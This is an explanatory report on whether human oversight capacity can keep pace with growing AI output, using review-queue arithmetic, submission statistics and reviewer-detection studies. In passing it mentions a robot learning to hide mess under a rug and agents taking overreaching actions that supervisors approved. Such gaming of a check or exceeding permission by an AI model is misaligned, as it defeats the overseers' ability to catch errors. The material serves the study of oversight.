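# Human oversight capacity and the growth of AI output

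## What oversight capacity is and why AI output strains it

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to check what AI systems produce and to step in when something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which someone has the job of monitoring a system and intervening in it to reduce the risks of using it for a particular task. Much regulation depends on this work. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) points out that such rules presuppose reviewers with enough time to scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is.

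*Oversight capacity* is the number of hours of qualified human attention available per period for checking AI output at the required depth. An hour from someone who cannot follow the material does not count. Organisations can add capacity by hiring and training, which takes months or years, while AI output can multiply within a year.

### Four kinds of oversight work

The most familiar kind of oversight is item review, in which someone looks at one output and decides whether to accept it, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a patient. Each item, such as a report, a letter or a change to a program, usually takes minutes or hours to review.

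In red-teaming, testers try to make a model behave harmfully so that they find its weaknesses before other people do. A tester might spend an afternoon trying to talk a bank's chatbot into revealing another customer's balance. Campaigns are a more practical unit for counting this work than single attempts, because a tester can always make one more attempt. A campaign covers one version of a model and one type of harm for a set number of tester-hours. When the developer changes the model, testers may have to redo much of that work.

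In incident triage, someone takes reports that something has gone wrong and decides which are real, how serious they are and who should deal with them. The unit of work is the report. Software maintainers do this every day. Willison (2026) quotes one maintainer, Armin Ronacher, on reports that people have reworded with an AI system before sending. Ronacher says these reports contain a real problem, but the rewording buries it under confident and mostly wrong guesses about the cause. Ronacher would rather have the command the person ran, what they expected, what happened and the exact error.

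An audit is a structured check of a system or its developer against stated requirements, usually by someone independent. An inspector who asks a clinic for proof that a doctor signed off its AI-written letters is conducting a small audit. Audits are counted in engagements, which vary enormously in size. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a meeting, similar to an oral thesis examination, in which auditors question the people responsible for one piece of AI research, without AI assistance. That piece may contain hundreds of code changes. The paper also describes a scheme by Brundage and colleagues whose stricter levels call for engagements lasting months.

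Hours are therefore the only measure common to all four, but hours of one kind of oversight can't always replace hours of another. A radiologist with a free afternoon usually can't do a red team's work, for example. An organisation can therefore have plenty of oversight capacity in total and still be short of the kind it needs.

### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose an office has four reviewers who check AI-drafted letters before they go out to customers. Each has 25 hours a week for reviewing after meetings and other duties. A proper check takes half an hour, and the number of letters then rises by half.

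| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Letters per week | 160 | 240 |
| Review load (letters × half an hour) | 80 hours | 120 hours |
| Oversight capacity | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Utilisation (load ÷ capacity) | 0.8 | 1.2 |

*Review load* is the number of items needing review multiplied by the human time each one needs. *Utilisation* is review load divided by capacity. At a utilisation of 0.8 the office has time to spare, but at 1.2 it is 20 hours short every week. If the shortfall persists, the office has reached *saturation*.

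The office can handle the missing 20 hours in three ways. If the reviewers keep spending half an hour on each letter, they finish 200 and leave 40, so the *backlog*, meaning the items waiting for review, grows by 40 a week. After ten weeks it reaches 400 letters, or two full weeks of all the reviewers' time. Alternatively, the manager can avoid a backlog by sending out 40 letters a week unread, but *coverage*, the share of items that a person reviews at all, then drops to 83%. The third option is *thinning*, which means keeping up with volume by giving each item less attention. If the reviewers spend 25 minutes on each letter, there is no backlog and coverage is 100%, and anyone looking at only those two figures would think the office was fine.

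Naito writes the underlying condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the reviewer time each needs at the depth the institution requires, and C is the capacity. Because L is the time required rather than the time spent, reading a 30-minute letter in 25 minutes does not reduce the load. If an office has only 25 minutes of capacity per letter, C divided by V × L is 0.83 whether it skips some letters or skims them all. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that skimming makes review worse. After promotions that cut the hours they have for each application, examiners search less, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid.

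People in the office can easily misread how this affects mistakes. Suppose that 5% of the letters contain a serious error, and that reviewers catch 80% of errors when they spend 30 minutes on a letter but only 70% when they spend 25 (again, invented figures). Before the rise there are 8 errors a week, of which reviewers catch 6.4 and miss 1.6. Afterwards there are 12, of which they catch 8.4 and miss 3.6. The manager sees reviewers catching more errors than before, but the *escaped errors*, the ones that get past review, have more than doubled.

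### When producing costs less than checking

Writing a complaint, a code change or a job application used to take some effort, which limited how many were submitted. Few organisations planned this limit, but many came to depend on it. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan lists 50 kinds of submission, from patent filings to freedom-of-information requests, for which AI has weakened or removed the limit, with evidence up to August 2026. Narayanan also grades the examples, and the evidence for some of them is weak.

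At one Californian cybersecurity firm, the time needed to draft a personalised sales email fell from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. At the new rate, eight hours of drafting would produce 640 emails instead of 32, but the recipients read no faster than before. These figures come from a trade publication and cover one firm, so the twentyfold increase is an example rather than an average.

Cover letters show a different kind of damage, with much better evidence. Narayanan cites a 2025 study by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs on Freelancer.com. Applicants who used AI got about 50% more callbacks, but the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 51%. A tailored letter had been a quick sign of a serious applicant. Once anyone could produce one, employers turned to work history instead. AI can therefore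 add to the review load in two ways, because more items arrive and the quick cues that helped people sort them stop working.

AI output also adds to the work of handling complaints. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, estimates from a small early sample that AI contributed to as many as 35% of the replies it gets to its initial assessments. AI makes some of these replies better organised, but others cite laws and past decisions that do not exist, and caseworkers have to check them. In some cases, professional representatives have answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages containing multiple inaccuracies. Financial firms, which receive similar complaints, have told the service that the operational effect on them is not yet significant.

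The European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, reports that complaints rose 54%, from 2,264 in 2024 to 3,490 in 2025. It has a team of around 75 to handle them, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. The office believes the rise came partly from chatbots suggesting the Ombudsman to people who asked for help, which made it easier to find out where to complain. It does not attribute the rise to AI-written complaints. Inquiries rose by only 19%, so the office opened about 14 for every 100 complaints, down from 18. Part of that drop may reflect complaints outside its remit, which it has been trying to reduce, but staff still have to read those before turning them away.

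*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a general economic model of the same gap. In the model, the cost to automate falls exponentially, while the cost to verify falls much more slowly because verification takes human time. The paper concludes that the scarce resource becomes "human verification bandwidth". The model is theoretical, but it fits one feature of how people adopted AI. The first popular uses were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. The gap appears in longer and more consequential work. It is wider in science because, as *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues, an author structures an argument once, but each reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

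Naito doubts that the problem will shrink as AI makes fewer mistakes, and explains why by splitting the time per item into three tasks. A reviewer has to work out what kind of statement they are reading (a fact, an inference, or an opinion), judge it, and then act on the judgment. Better accuracy reduces the time spent judging, though largely because people check less carefully when errors are rare. It doesn't reduce the time spent acting, since every accepted bug report still needs a fix. The argument seems right about acting. But nobody has established whether total time per item is rising or falling, and Naito's own calculations include the case where it does not grow.

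Naito also limits the claim to fields that are open to any submitter, such as patents, court filings and peer review. It doesn't cover a company's own AI agents, because the company decides how many to run. Even so, firms often get this wrong. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes companies that budget for AI licences before people to verify the results, and compares this to adding machines at the start of a production line without adding inspectors at the end, which moves the queue to the next stage.

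### Scalable oversight

AI researchers were worrying about scarce human attention well before they had this much output to check. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists *scalable oversight* as one of five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot would learn from a person who spent a few hours inspecting the result, but nobody has time to do that for every training example. The robot must learn mostly from signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that learns only from visible dirt may hide the mess under the rug. The paper treats human feedback as a "limited oversight budget" and discusses ways to use it more efficiently. It suggests an experiment that would give a learning system its true score on only a random 10% of its attempts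 and test whether it could learn nearly as fast as it would with every score.

The term later took on a second meaning. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used it for the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills involved. This is a problem of difficulty, which extra hours do not solve if the reviewer cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) discussed both meanings but kept the older emphasis on limited resources and bandwidth.

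Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They know of no research on scaling *human* oversight to large volumes of output, such as the code and experiments of automated AI research. As part of their case, they quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, similarly writes that a person may be able to follow one AI agent in detail but not hundreds, so the supervisor's job becomes deciding which agents to look at.

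### Does oversight fail like a hospital?

It is an open question whether AI oversight behaves like an overcrowded hospital, where staff cope as the beds fill until, at some threshold, things get worse very quickly. The comparison combines the claims that capacity is flat, that demand grows exponentially, and that failure is sudden, but any of these can be true without the others.

Flat capacity does no harm by itself. In Naito's example, a fixed medical staff uses AI for diagnosis, and the volume of work follows a caseload that the institution controls. Capacity is also not strictly flat. Hiring raises it, and Catalini and colleagues argue that automating junior work can shrink it by removing the apprenticeship through which people become expert enough to verify anything.

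Exponential growth means that demand multiplies by the same factor in each period. A single year's rise of 54%, like the European Ombudsman's, doesn't establish this, because it might be the first of many such years or a one-off step to a higher level that an office could eventually staff for. Even exponential growth need not make oversight collapse suddenly, though it can gradually reduce the share of output that gets checked. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) works through a case in which machines can do a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the rest. The checked share is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the volume doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 40%. Another doubling takes it to 30%.

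Sudden failure does not require growth. In the letter office at its original 160 letters a week, one resignation cuts capacity from 100 hours to 75 against a load of 80. A backlog starts even though no extra letters have arrived, but at first it grows by only ten letters a week. For it to grow quickly, the overload has to create more work, for example because customers write in to ask about late letters. There are hints of such a loop in real offices. The Financial Ombudsman Service says that heavy use of AI in some cases has led to more escalations and to mistaken complaints about its own service, which take staff away from other cases.

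The comparison could also mislead because patients waiting in a corridor are easy to see, whereas less thorough review leaves no visible queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the state in which AI agents act faster than people can follow, and warns that it can be under way long before any particular failure gets through. Reviewers come to trust the system too readily, tire of approving requests and eventually lose the skill to judge them. Oversight could therefore decline gradually for a year and still look like a sudden failure to people who first hear of it when something goes wrong.

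## Forecasting when review demand will exceed capacity

An office that knows how busy its reviewers are and how fast the review load is growing can estimate when the load will reach capacity. Naito derives that date from the condition that review load (V × L) must not exceed capacity (C).

### The crossing time

Let s be capacity divided by present load. An office with 120 reviewer-hours a week and 80 hours of work has an s of 1.5, or a utilisation of two-thirds. Let g be the yearly growth of the load, so that after t years the load is (1 + g)^t times what it is today. If capacity stays flat, the load reaches it when (1 + g)^t = s. Taking logarithms gives the crossing time:

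t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

At 30% growth, this is 0.405 divided by 0.262, or about a year and a half. If the load doubles every year, it is 0.405 divided by 0.693, or about seven months.

The growth rate g covers both the number of items and the review time per item, and the two multiply. If each year an office receives 20% more items and each item takes 10% longer to review, the load grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32, or 32% a year.

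Doubling review capacity delays the point at which demand exceeds it by ln(2)/ln(1 + g) years, where g is the annual growth rate of demand. That is 2.6 years at 30% growth and one year at 100%. Each doubling adds the same delay but needs twice as many new reviewers as the one before.

Most offices hire, so assuming flat capacity is pessimistic. If an office adds the same number of reviewers every year, its capacity grows linearly, and the load reaches capacity when (1 + g)^t = s(1 + at), where a is the yearly addition as a share of today's capacity. This equation has to be solved numerically. Naito proves that the load always overtakes capacity in this case, however large a is. If capacity instead compounds at a rate h, the load reaches it at time ln(s) / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h)] when h is less than g, and never does otherwise. An office that relies on human reviewers therefore has to grow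 its workforce at least as fast as the load to keep up indefinitely.

| Starting from s = 1.5 | Load grows 30% a year | Load doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity stays flat | 1.5 years | 7 months |
| Capacity grows each year by 15% of today's level | 2.9 years | 9 months |
| Capacity grows 15% a year, compounded | 3.3 years | 9 months |
| Capacity doubles now, then stays flat | 4.2 years | 19 months |

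Slowing growth multiplies the time left before demand exceeds capacity, whereas extra capacity only adds to it. Cutting growth from 30% to 15% makes that time 1.9 times as long. The office above would have 2.9 years instead of 1.5, which is less than it would get by doubling its staff. But an office with three times the capacity it needs would go from 4.2 years to 7.9 by halving growth, and only to 6.8 by doubling staff. To last ten years, the first office would need about nine times its present capacity at 30% growth, but less than three times at 15%. Naito is therefore right that slowing growth does more in the long run, but an office already near capacity may gain more from hiring first.

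The same formula gives the utilisation at which to start hiring. If recruiting and training a reviewer takes nine months, the office has to start at 0.82 with 30% annual growth. If the load doubles every year, it has to start at 0.59, when two-fifths of its reviewers' time is still free and a request for more staff may look hard to justify.

A year after the crossing date, an office with flat capacity can still do 77% of the required work if the load grows 30% a year, or half if the load doubles each year. However, the model leaves out loss of accuracy among overloaded reviewers, which could make the decline much steeper.

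### How far to trust the model

Naito calls V × L ≤ C an uncalibrated hypothesis and has not fitted it to any institution's records. Naito ran 100,000 simulations of the model with parameters drawn at random from assumed ranges. Institutions started with 10% to 50% of their capacity in use. Each year, volume grew by 10% to 27%, time per item grew by 10% to 40%, and capacity rose by 10% to 20% of its starting level. In the median simulation, the load exceeded capacity in year five. When Naito raised volume growth to between 50% and 100% a year, this happened within two years.

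The five-year figure depends heavily on how fast time per item grows, which nobody has measured. At the middle of Naito's ranges, volume grows by about 18% a year and time per item by 25%, so time per item accounts for more than half of the growth in load. With no growth in time per item, load exceeded capacity later, but still did so within 30 years in 94.5% of the simulations. Naito does not offer the model as a prediction for any particular field.

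### How fast submissions are growing

For research papers, Naito relies on a 2025 study in *Science* by Kusumegi and colleagues, which covered more than two million preprints (papers that authors post before peer review). Authors who adopted language models then produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. The study links the increase to AI more directly than most evidence does, because it looks at the people who adopted the tools. But the increase happens only once per author. If every author adopted the tools over three years, output would grow by about 7% to 24% a year over that period, and then this source of growth would end. Naito's range for volume growth comes from a similar conversion, which Naito describes as plausible but not established.

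Some fields are growing faster. Mathematics submissions to the preprint server arXiv were 33.5% higher in January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to a count by Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) that Naito cites. The count covers the whole field and doesn't separate the effect of AI from other causes. Preprints also add to peer reviewers' work only if their authors submit them to journals or conferences.

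The patent figure is more dramatic but covers a single month. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Naito takes the number from the trade publication Nikkei xTECH, which linked the surge to cheaper drafting with AI. That explanation may well be right, but we can't tell from the number alone how much of the surge came from AI, and one month isn't enough to estimate a yearly growth rate. If filings then went back to normal, the office would have about 1.7 extra months of work, which it could clear in three and a half months with an s of 1.5. Applicants in Japan also have to request examination separately, so a filing doesn't immediately take up an examiner's time.

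A much longer series comes from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit-reporting companies. The figures below are from its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), and the growth rates are calculated from them.

| Year | Complaints received | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 68% |
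| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 29% |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 92% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 108% |

AI can't explain all of this growth, though it looks like the compound growth in Naito's model. Complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Of the complaints in 2025, 88% were about credit or consumer reports, and the Bureau mainly points to credit-repair firms and social media personalities who give credit advice. It also reports more people complaining, more complaints per session and more people coming back. The Bureau lists language models and AI agents as a further complication but gives no figure for their effect. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* adds a scam that spread on TikTok as a likely factor.

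There is direct evidence that people use AI to write these complaints. Kim and Shin (2023), in *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, ran an AI detector over more than a million of them, in data later extended to 2024, and found a significant rise in language model use. The finding doesn't show how many of the people who used AI would have complained anyway. AI detectors also make mistakes, particularly with text by non-native English speakers.

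Extending the 2021–2023 trend in complaints to the Bureau would have given a forecast of about 2.8 million for 2025, well under half the number that arrived.

Yet this increase did not create a queue at the Bureau. It forwards most complaints to the companies concerned, and in 2025 it sent 97% of those within a day. By early March 2026, only 0.03% of that year's complaints were still pending with it. Forwarding a complaint takes very little time, so volume could grow almost nineteenfold in six years without overwhelming the Bureau. The companies had to do the investigating, and they returned about 470,000 complaints as suspected fraud. More than 90% of those returns came from a single credit-reporting company. The quality of the information did suffer. According to the law firm Goodwin's *the bureau moves to clean up a complaint system* (2026), the Bureau has warned that its data no longer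 give a reliable picture of the market.

In the UK, submissions seem to be growing more in length than in number. The evidence comes from a November 2026 Guardian report, as retold by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026). Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom-of-information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous peak. An organisation of local government lawyers said that most complaints had become ten times as long, with one reaching about 200 pages. A union representing staff in MPs' offices said that some offices' caseloads had at least doubled, and one caseworker estimated that AI had played some part in about half of the emails their office received. Apart from the count of requests, these are impressions from people doing the work. Complaints that are ten times as long also may not take ten times as long to read, since much of the text is repetitive.

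Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, found a similar pattern more widely. They searched 12 countries for cases where officials or reputable outside sources had blamed AI for a surge in demand for a public service, and found 84. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. The cases included German social courts, where some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Some of those courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims.

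Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their collection can't show how common such surges are or how much AI contributed to them. They included only services where someone had already blamed AI, and officials notice a rambling 40-page letter more easily than a short form that a chatbot filled in. Demand in some services began rising before ChatGPT appeared. They judge the effects so far to be moderate but say their method probably misses other cases.

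### Whether review demand grows as fast as output

A tenfold rise in AI output doesn't necessarily mean ten times as much to review. The best data on this comes from software, because developers leave a record at each stage of their work. They save changes in small bundles called commits, ask colleagues to review a set of changes through a pull request, and then publish a release.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows their estimates for a developer who has adopted three successive kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents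 that work on their own.

| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files touched | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity rose by 180% and software releases by only 30%. Reviewers work on pull requests, which rose by about 150%, so the release figure understates the growth in their workload. Releases may even have risen so little because reviewers were overloaded. Demirer and colleagues argue that human work at the later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing releases, limits how much faster software is released when AI speeds up the early stages.

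They measure this with an elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more AI-written code can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage. Their estimate of 0.25 means it hardly can. In their model, if code and human effort start out equally important at some stage, doubling the code raises that stage's output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, and the excess code waits for someone to deal with it.

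Each pull request may also have become much bigger. Dividing the increase in lines of code (17.3 times) by the increase in pull requests (2.5 times) gives about seven times as many lines per pull request. This figure is very rough because the two estimates cover different sets of developers, some changes never go through a pull request, and coding agents tend to write more verbose code. Still, counting only pull requests could miss a large part of the extra work.

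Other features of the study mean an organisation shouldn't simply plan for 2.5 times as many requests. The estimates average each developer's percentage change, and the least active developers had the largest gains. With agents that work alongside them, the least active quarter made 217% more commits and the most active quarter 62% more. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. The study also covers only public projects, which may differ from a company's private code.

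*Output that nobody submits.* A developer might ask an AI system for ten versions of a function and submit one. The other nine take some of the developer's time but add nothing to a colleague's review queue. Demirer and colleagues can't measure how much code developers discard this way, because their data exclude deleted work and unfinished side branches. Developers may also filter out less as agents work more independently. Agents working on their own increased developers' commits by 34% but their pull requests by 72%, because the agents can open pull requests themselves.

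*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that total commit volume fell after AI adoption in a sample of open-source projects. It analyzed projects rather than individual developers, so the result doesn't contradict the GitHub study, but it shows that a team can't assume its review queue will grow just because its members have started using AI.

If AI adoption raises each person's output once and growth then levels off, whether demand exceeds capacity depends on how high the load ends up. With an s of 1.5 and flat capacity, an office can absorb a total rise of up to 50%. Suppose half of the people who submit papers to it adopt AI and each submits 89.3% more, the top of the range for preprints. The load rises by about 45%, which is just within capacity. If everyone adopts AI, the load rises by about 89% and exceeds capacity. The compound-growth formula would give a date for exceeding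 capacity in both cases, even though this happens only in the second.

In software, though, new models keep causing further jumps in output. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, soon after its release. Its effect on their commits fell and then stabilised over the following months, but rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The first weeks after adoption are also a poor guide to later output, because people experiment with a new tool. In the first ten weeks, commits by agents working on their own came to 85% of a developer's previous output, but by weeks 21 to 30 they had settled at 34%. A forecast based on the first two months would have been far too high, and one that assumed a permanent plateau would have missed the increase that came with the next model.

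*Changes in time per item.* Faster reviewing could in principle offset rising volume. If volume grows by 30% a year, time per item has to fall by 23% a year to keep the load constant. After three years, a check that takes half an hour today would have to take less than 14 minutes and still catch as many errors. The longer complaints in the UK suggest that time per item is rising instead, but nobody has measured how much longer they take to handle properly. Naito suggests that institutions track their own review times. But if the average falls from 30 minutes to 20, the items may have become easier to check, or reviewers may have started to skim.

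## Measuring how much a reviewer can check

Reviewers can clear more items just by reading faster, so throughput is a poor measure of how much they can check unless it is reported with the share of faults they catch. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut review time per line of code by 40%. The paper gives figures only for speed, so the engineers may have skimmed.

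### The detection curve

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use this formula for how review time reduces missed faults:

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−kr)

Here r is the time a reviewer spends on an item, and p(r) is the chance that they miss a fault in it. That chance is p₀ with no review, and p₀ equals 1 unless some other check comes first. The chance never falls below p∞, however long the reviewer looks, because there are some faults they can't detect. For example, a reviewer without access to the account can't spot a wrong balance in a letter. The rate k is how quickly the reviewer finds the faults they can detect.

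If a report reviewer has p₀ = 1, p∞ = 0.1 and k = 0.1 per minute (invented figures), their chance of missing a fault after ten minutes is 0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−1), or 43%.

| Minutes per report | Faults missed | Faults caught | Gain from the last ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 57% | 57 points |
| 20 | 22% | 78% | 21 points |
| 30 | 14% | 86% | 8 points |
| 40 | 12% | 88% | 3 points |

With the diminishing returns on this curve, an office that can't review everything properly catches more faults by skimming every report than by reading a third of them carefully. Suppose it has ten hours for 60 reports, six of which contain a fault. If the reviewers spend ten minutes on each report, they catch 3.4 of the six faults on average. If they instead spend half an hour on each of 20 randomly chosen reports and skip the rest, they catch only 1.7.

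But the curve assumes that reviewers start finding faults in the first minute. If they need eight minutes to understand a report first, a ten-minute check catches 16% of faults and a half-hour check catches 80%. Skimming all 60 reports then catches 1.0 fault, while reading 20 of them properly catches 1.6. An office therefore has to measure its own curve before it can choose between thinning and lower coverage.

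Bartolucci and Vivo assume their curve and don't fit it to data. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, takes a similar exponential curve from the mathematics of searching for hidden targets and tests it on an AI reviewer checking financial briefs. The reviewer caught 32% of planted wrong figures with one look-up in the companies' accounts, 48% with three, and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every line. The first look-up helped most, but each later one still added eight or nine percentage points. The exponential curve fitted only slightly better than a straight line, and the test involved no people.

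### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The best evidence on how people review when they have less time comes from the US Patent Office. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) covers 1.4 million applications reviewed by about 9,000 examiners. The office sets the expected hours per application by technical field and pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by 10% to 15%. An examiner of AI patents gets 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the study and 23.4 at the highest.

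Supervisors assign most applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners don't receive easier cases. Frakes and Wasserman also compared examiners with their own earlier records, so differences between strict and lenient examiners don't explain the results. As hours fell by about half, the share of applications that examiners granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls. They estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as the lowest grade gets, the overall grant rate would fall from 68% to about 54%.

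Grant rates jumped at promotions, and examiners who stayed at the top grade for several years became slightly stricter, so growing experience doesn't seem to explain the rise. The last two promotions also let examiners sign off more of their own work, which might have made them more lenient, but grant rates had already risen at earlier promotions that didn't.

Time pressure makes patent examiners more likely to approve applications, because an examiner who can't state a ground for refusal must grant the patent. Refusing an invention as obvious often means combining several earlier documents, and examiners made fewer such refusals when they had less time. A similar bias seems likely wherever rejecting an item takes more work than approving it.

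The study doesn't measure the share of faults caught, because nobody knows which of the extra patents were invalid. Owners were generally less likely to renew patents granted by more time-pressed examiners, and later patents cited those patents less, which suggests lower quality. In the simplest version of the analysis, each promotion raised the grant rate by about three or four percentage points. Scrutiny seems to have declined steadily rather than collapsing at a threshold, at least down to half the original hours.

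### Inspection rates for code

An older study, AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, recommended reviewing about 200 lines at a time, never more than 400, and reading fewer than 500 lines an hour. Reviewers who exceeded those limits found fewer defects per line. But the study didn't measure what share of the defects they caught, and large changes may contain fewer defects per line to begin with.

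Thorough checks can be far slower. *Bugdar* (2025), which describes an AI security reviewer, reports that two engineers at one company took ten days to audit 10,000 lines of smart-contract code and still missed some vulnerabilities. Assuming eight-hour days, that is about 60 lines per person-hour, roughly an eighth of the older limit. An hourly rate is therefore useful only for the type of code and depth of review it was measured on.

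AI assistance doesn't necessarily help reviewers find serious problems faster. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones, and saved no time.

Recent data from real projects show reviewers spreading their attention more thinly. Bodkin and colleagues compared human comments on code in open-source AI projects in early 2024 and mid-2026. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. People still formally reviewed about 80% of those other changes, so measuring only the share of changes reviewed would have missed the decline. The decline might partly reflect better or wordier code, and Bodkin and colleagues did not count the faults that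 reviewers missed.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 sets of changes across 182 projects and found that each extra file in a set cut the odds of a reviewer commenting on any given file by about 8.7%. With ten extra files, the odds fall to about 40% of what they were. However, files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, so the number of comments is a poor measure of what reviewers catch.

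### Tired reviewers, rare faults and misplaced trust

Reviewers' attention declines even within one review. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and others in which 106 people reviewed code spread over several files. They were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last, and they spent less time on the last. The gap is much smaller in the projects Rahman and colleagues studied, where the first file later appeared in bug fixes 56.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the thirtieth.

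People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, as Naito notes. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. As an AI system improves, its remaining errors may therefore become harder to catch.

Lijo shows that checking less when errors are rare can be sensible. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to fix, but leads to 600 minutes of lost time if the reviewer misses it. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who minimises total time lets errors through in about 0.85% of documents, whether the AI makes errors in 2% of them or in 20%. A better AI system shortens the checking but doesn't improve the finished work until its error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile.

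Reviewers can also trust a system more than it deserves, a tendency known as *automation bias*. Lijo reanalyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and others, in which consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. A third group, who also received an overview of how to prompt the model, took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo points out that the consultants may have trusted the model too much or may have had little reason to check carefully.

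When an AI agent asks people directly for permission, they also approve actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who supervised an agent through permission requests approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. The figure comes from an exploratory analysis of a single experiment, so it may not apply to other agents or workplaces.

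### Running a planted-error test

An organisation can measure detection directly with a planted-error test, in which it inserts known faults into the normal queue and counts how many its reviewers catch. Someone must be able to stop every planted fault from taking effect, even if a reviewer approves it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this test for people who approve AI agents' actions. In its version, the tester submits harmless but clearly wrong proposals and blocks them before they take effect.

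*How many faults to plant.* If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted faults, the margin of error is about eight points either way. Comparing two workloads takes more planted faults. In the letter office, cutting each check from 30 minutes to 25 lowered detection from 80% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of confirming a drop of that size at the 5% significance level, the office needs to plant about 290 faults at each workload. Confirming a drop from 80% to 60% takes only about 80 at each.

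An office that handles 160 letters a week and plants four faults among them would need 73 weeks at each workload to detect the smaller drop and 20 weeks to detect the larger one. Planting more faults would shorten the test, but faults would no longer be rare and reviewers might look harder. A small office may be able to detect only large drops. The office should also spread the faults across several reviewers, because a test of 80 faults on one person measures only that person's performance.

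The office could vary each reviewer's load between 8, 10, 12 and 14 letters a day, in random order, keeping each load for at least a week. With five hours a day for reviewing and half an hour per letter, these loads correspond to a utilisation of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. Random order keeps practice or a difficult month from distorting the comparison. The kinds of letters and planted faults should stay the same throughout.

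The office also has to count how many good letters reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault. In one part of *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that review chip designs, twelve systems missed only about 6% of real bugs but rejected 22% of the correct designs.

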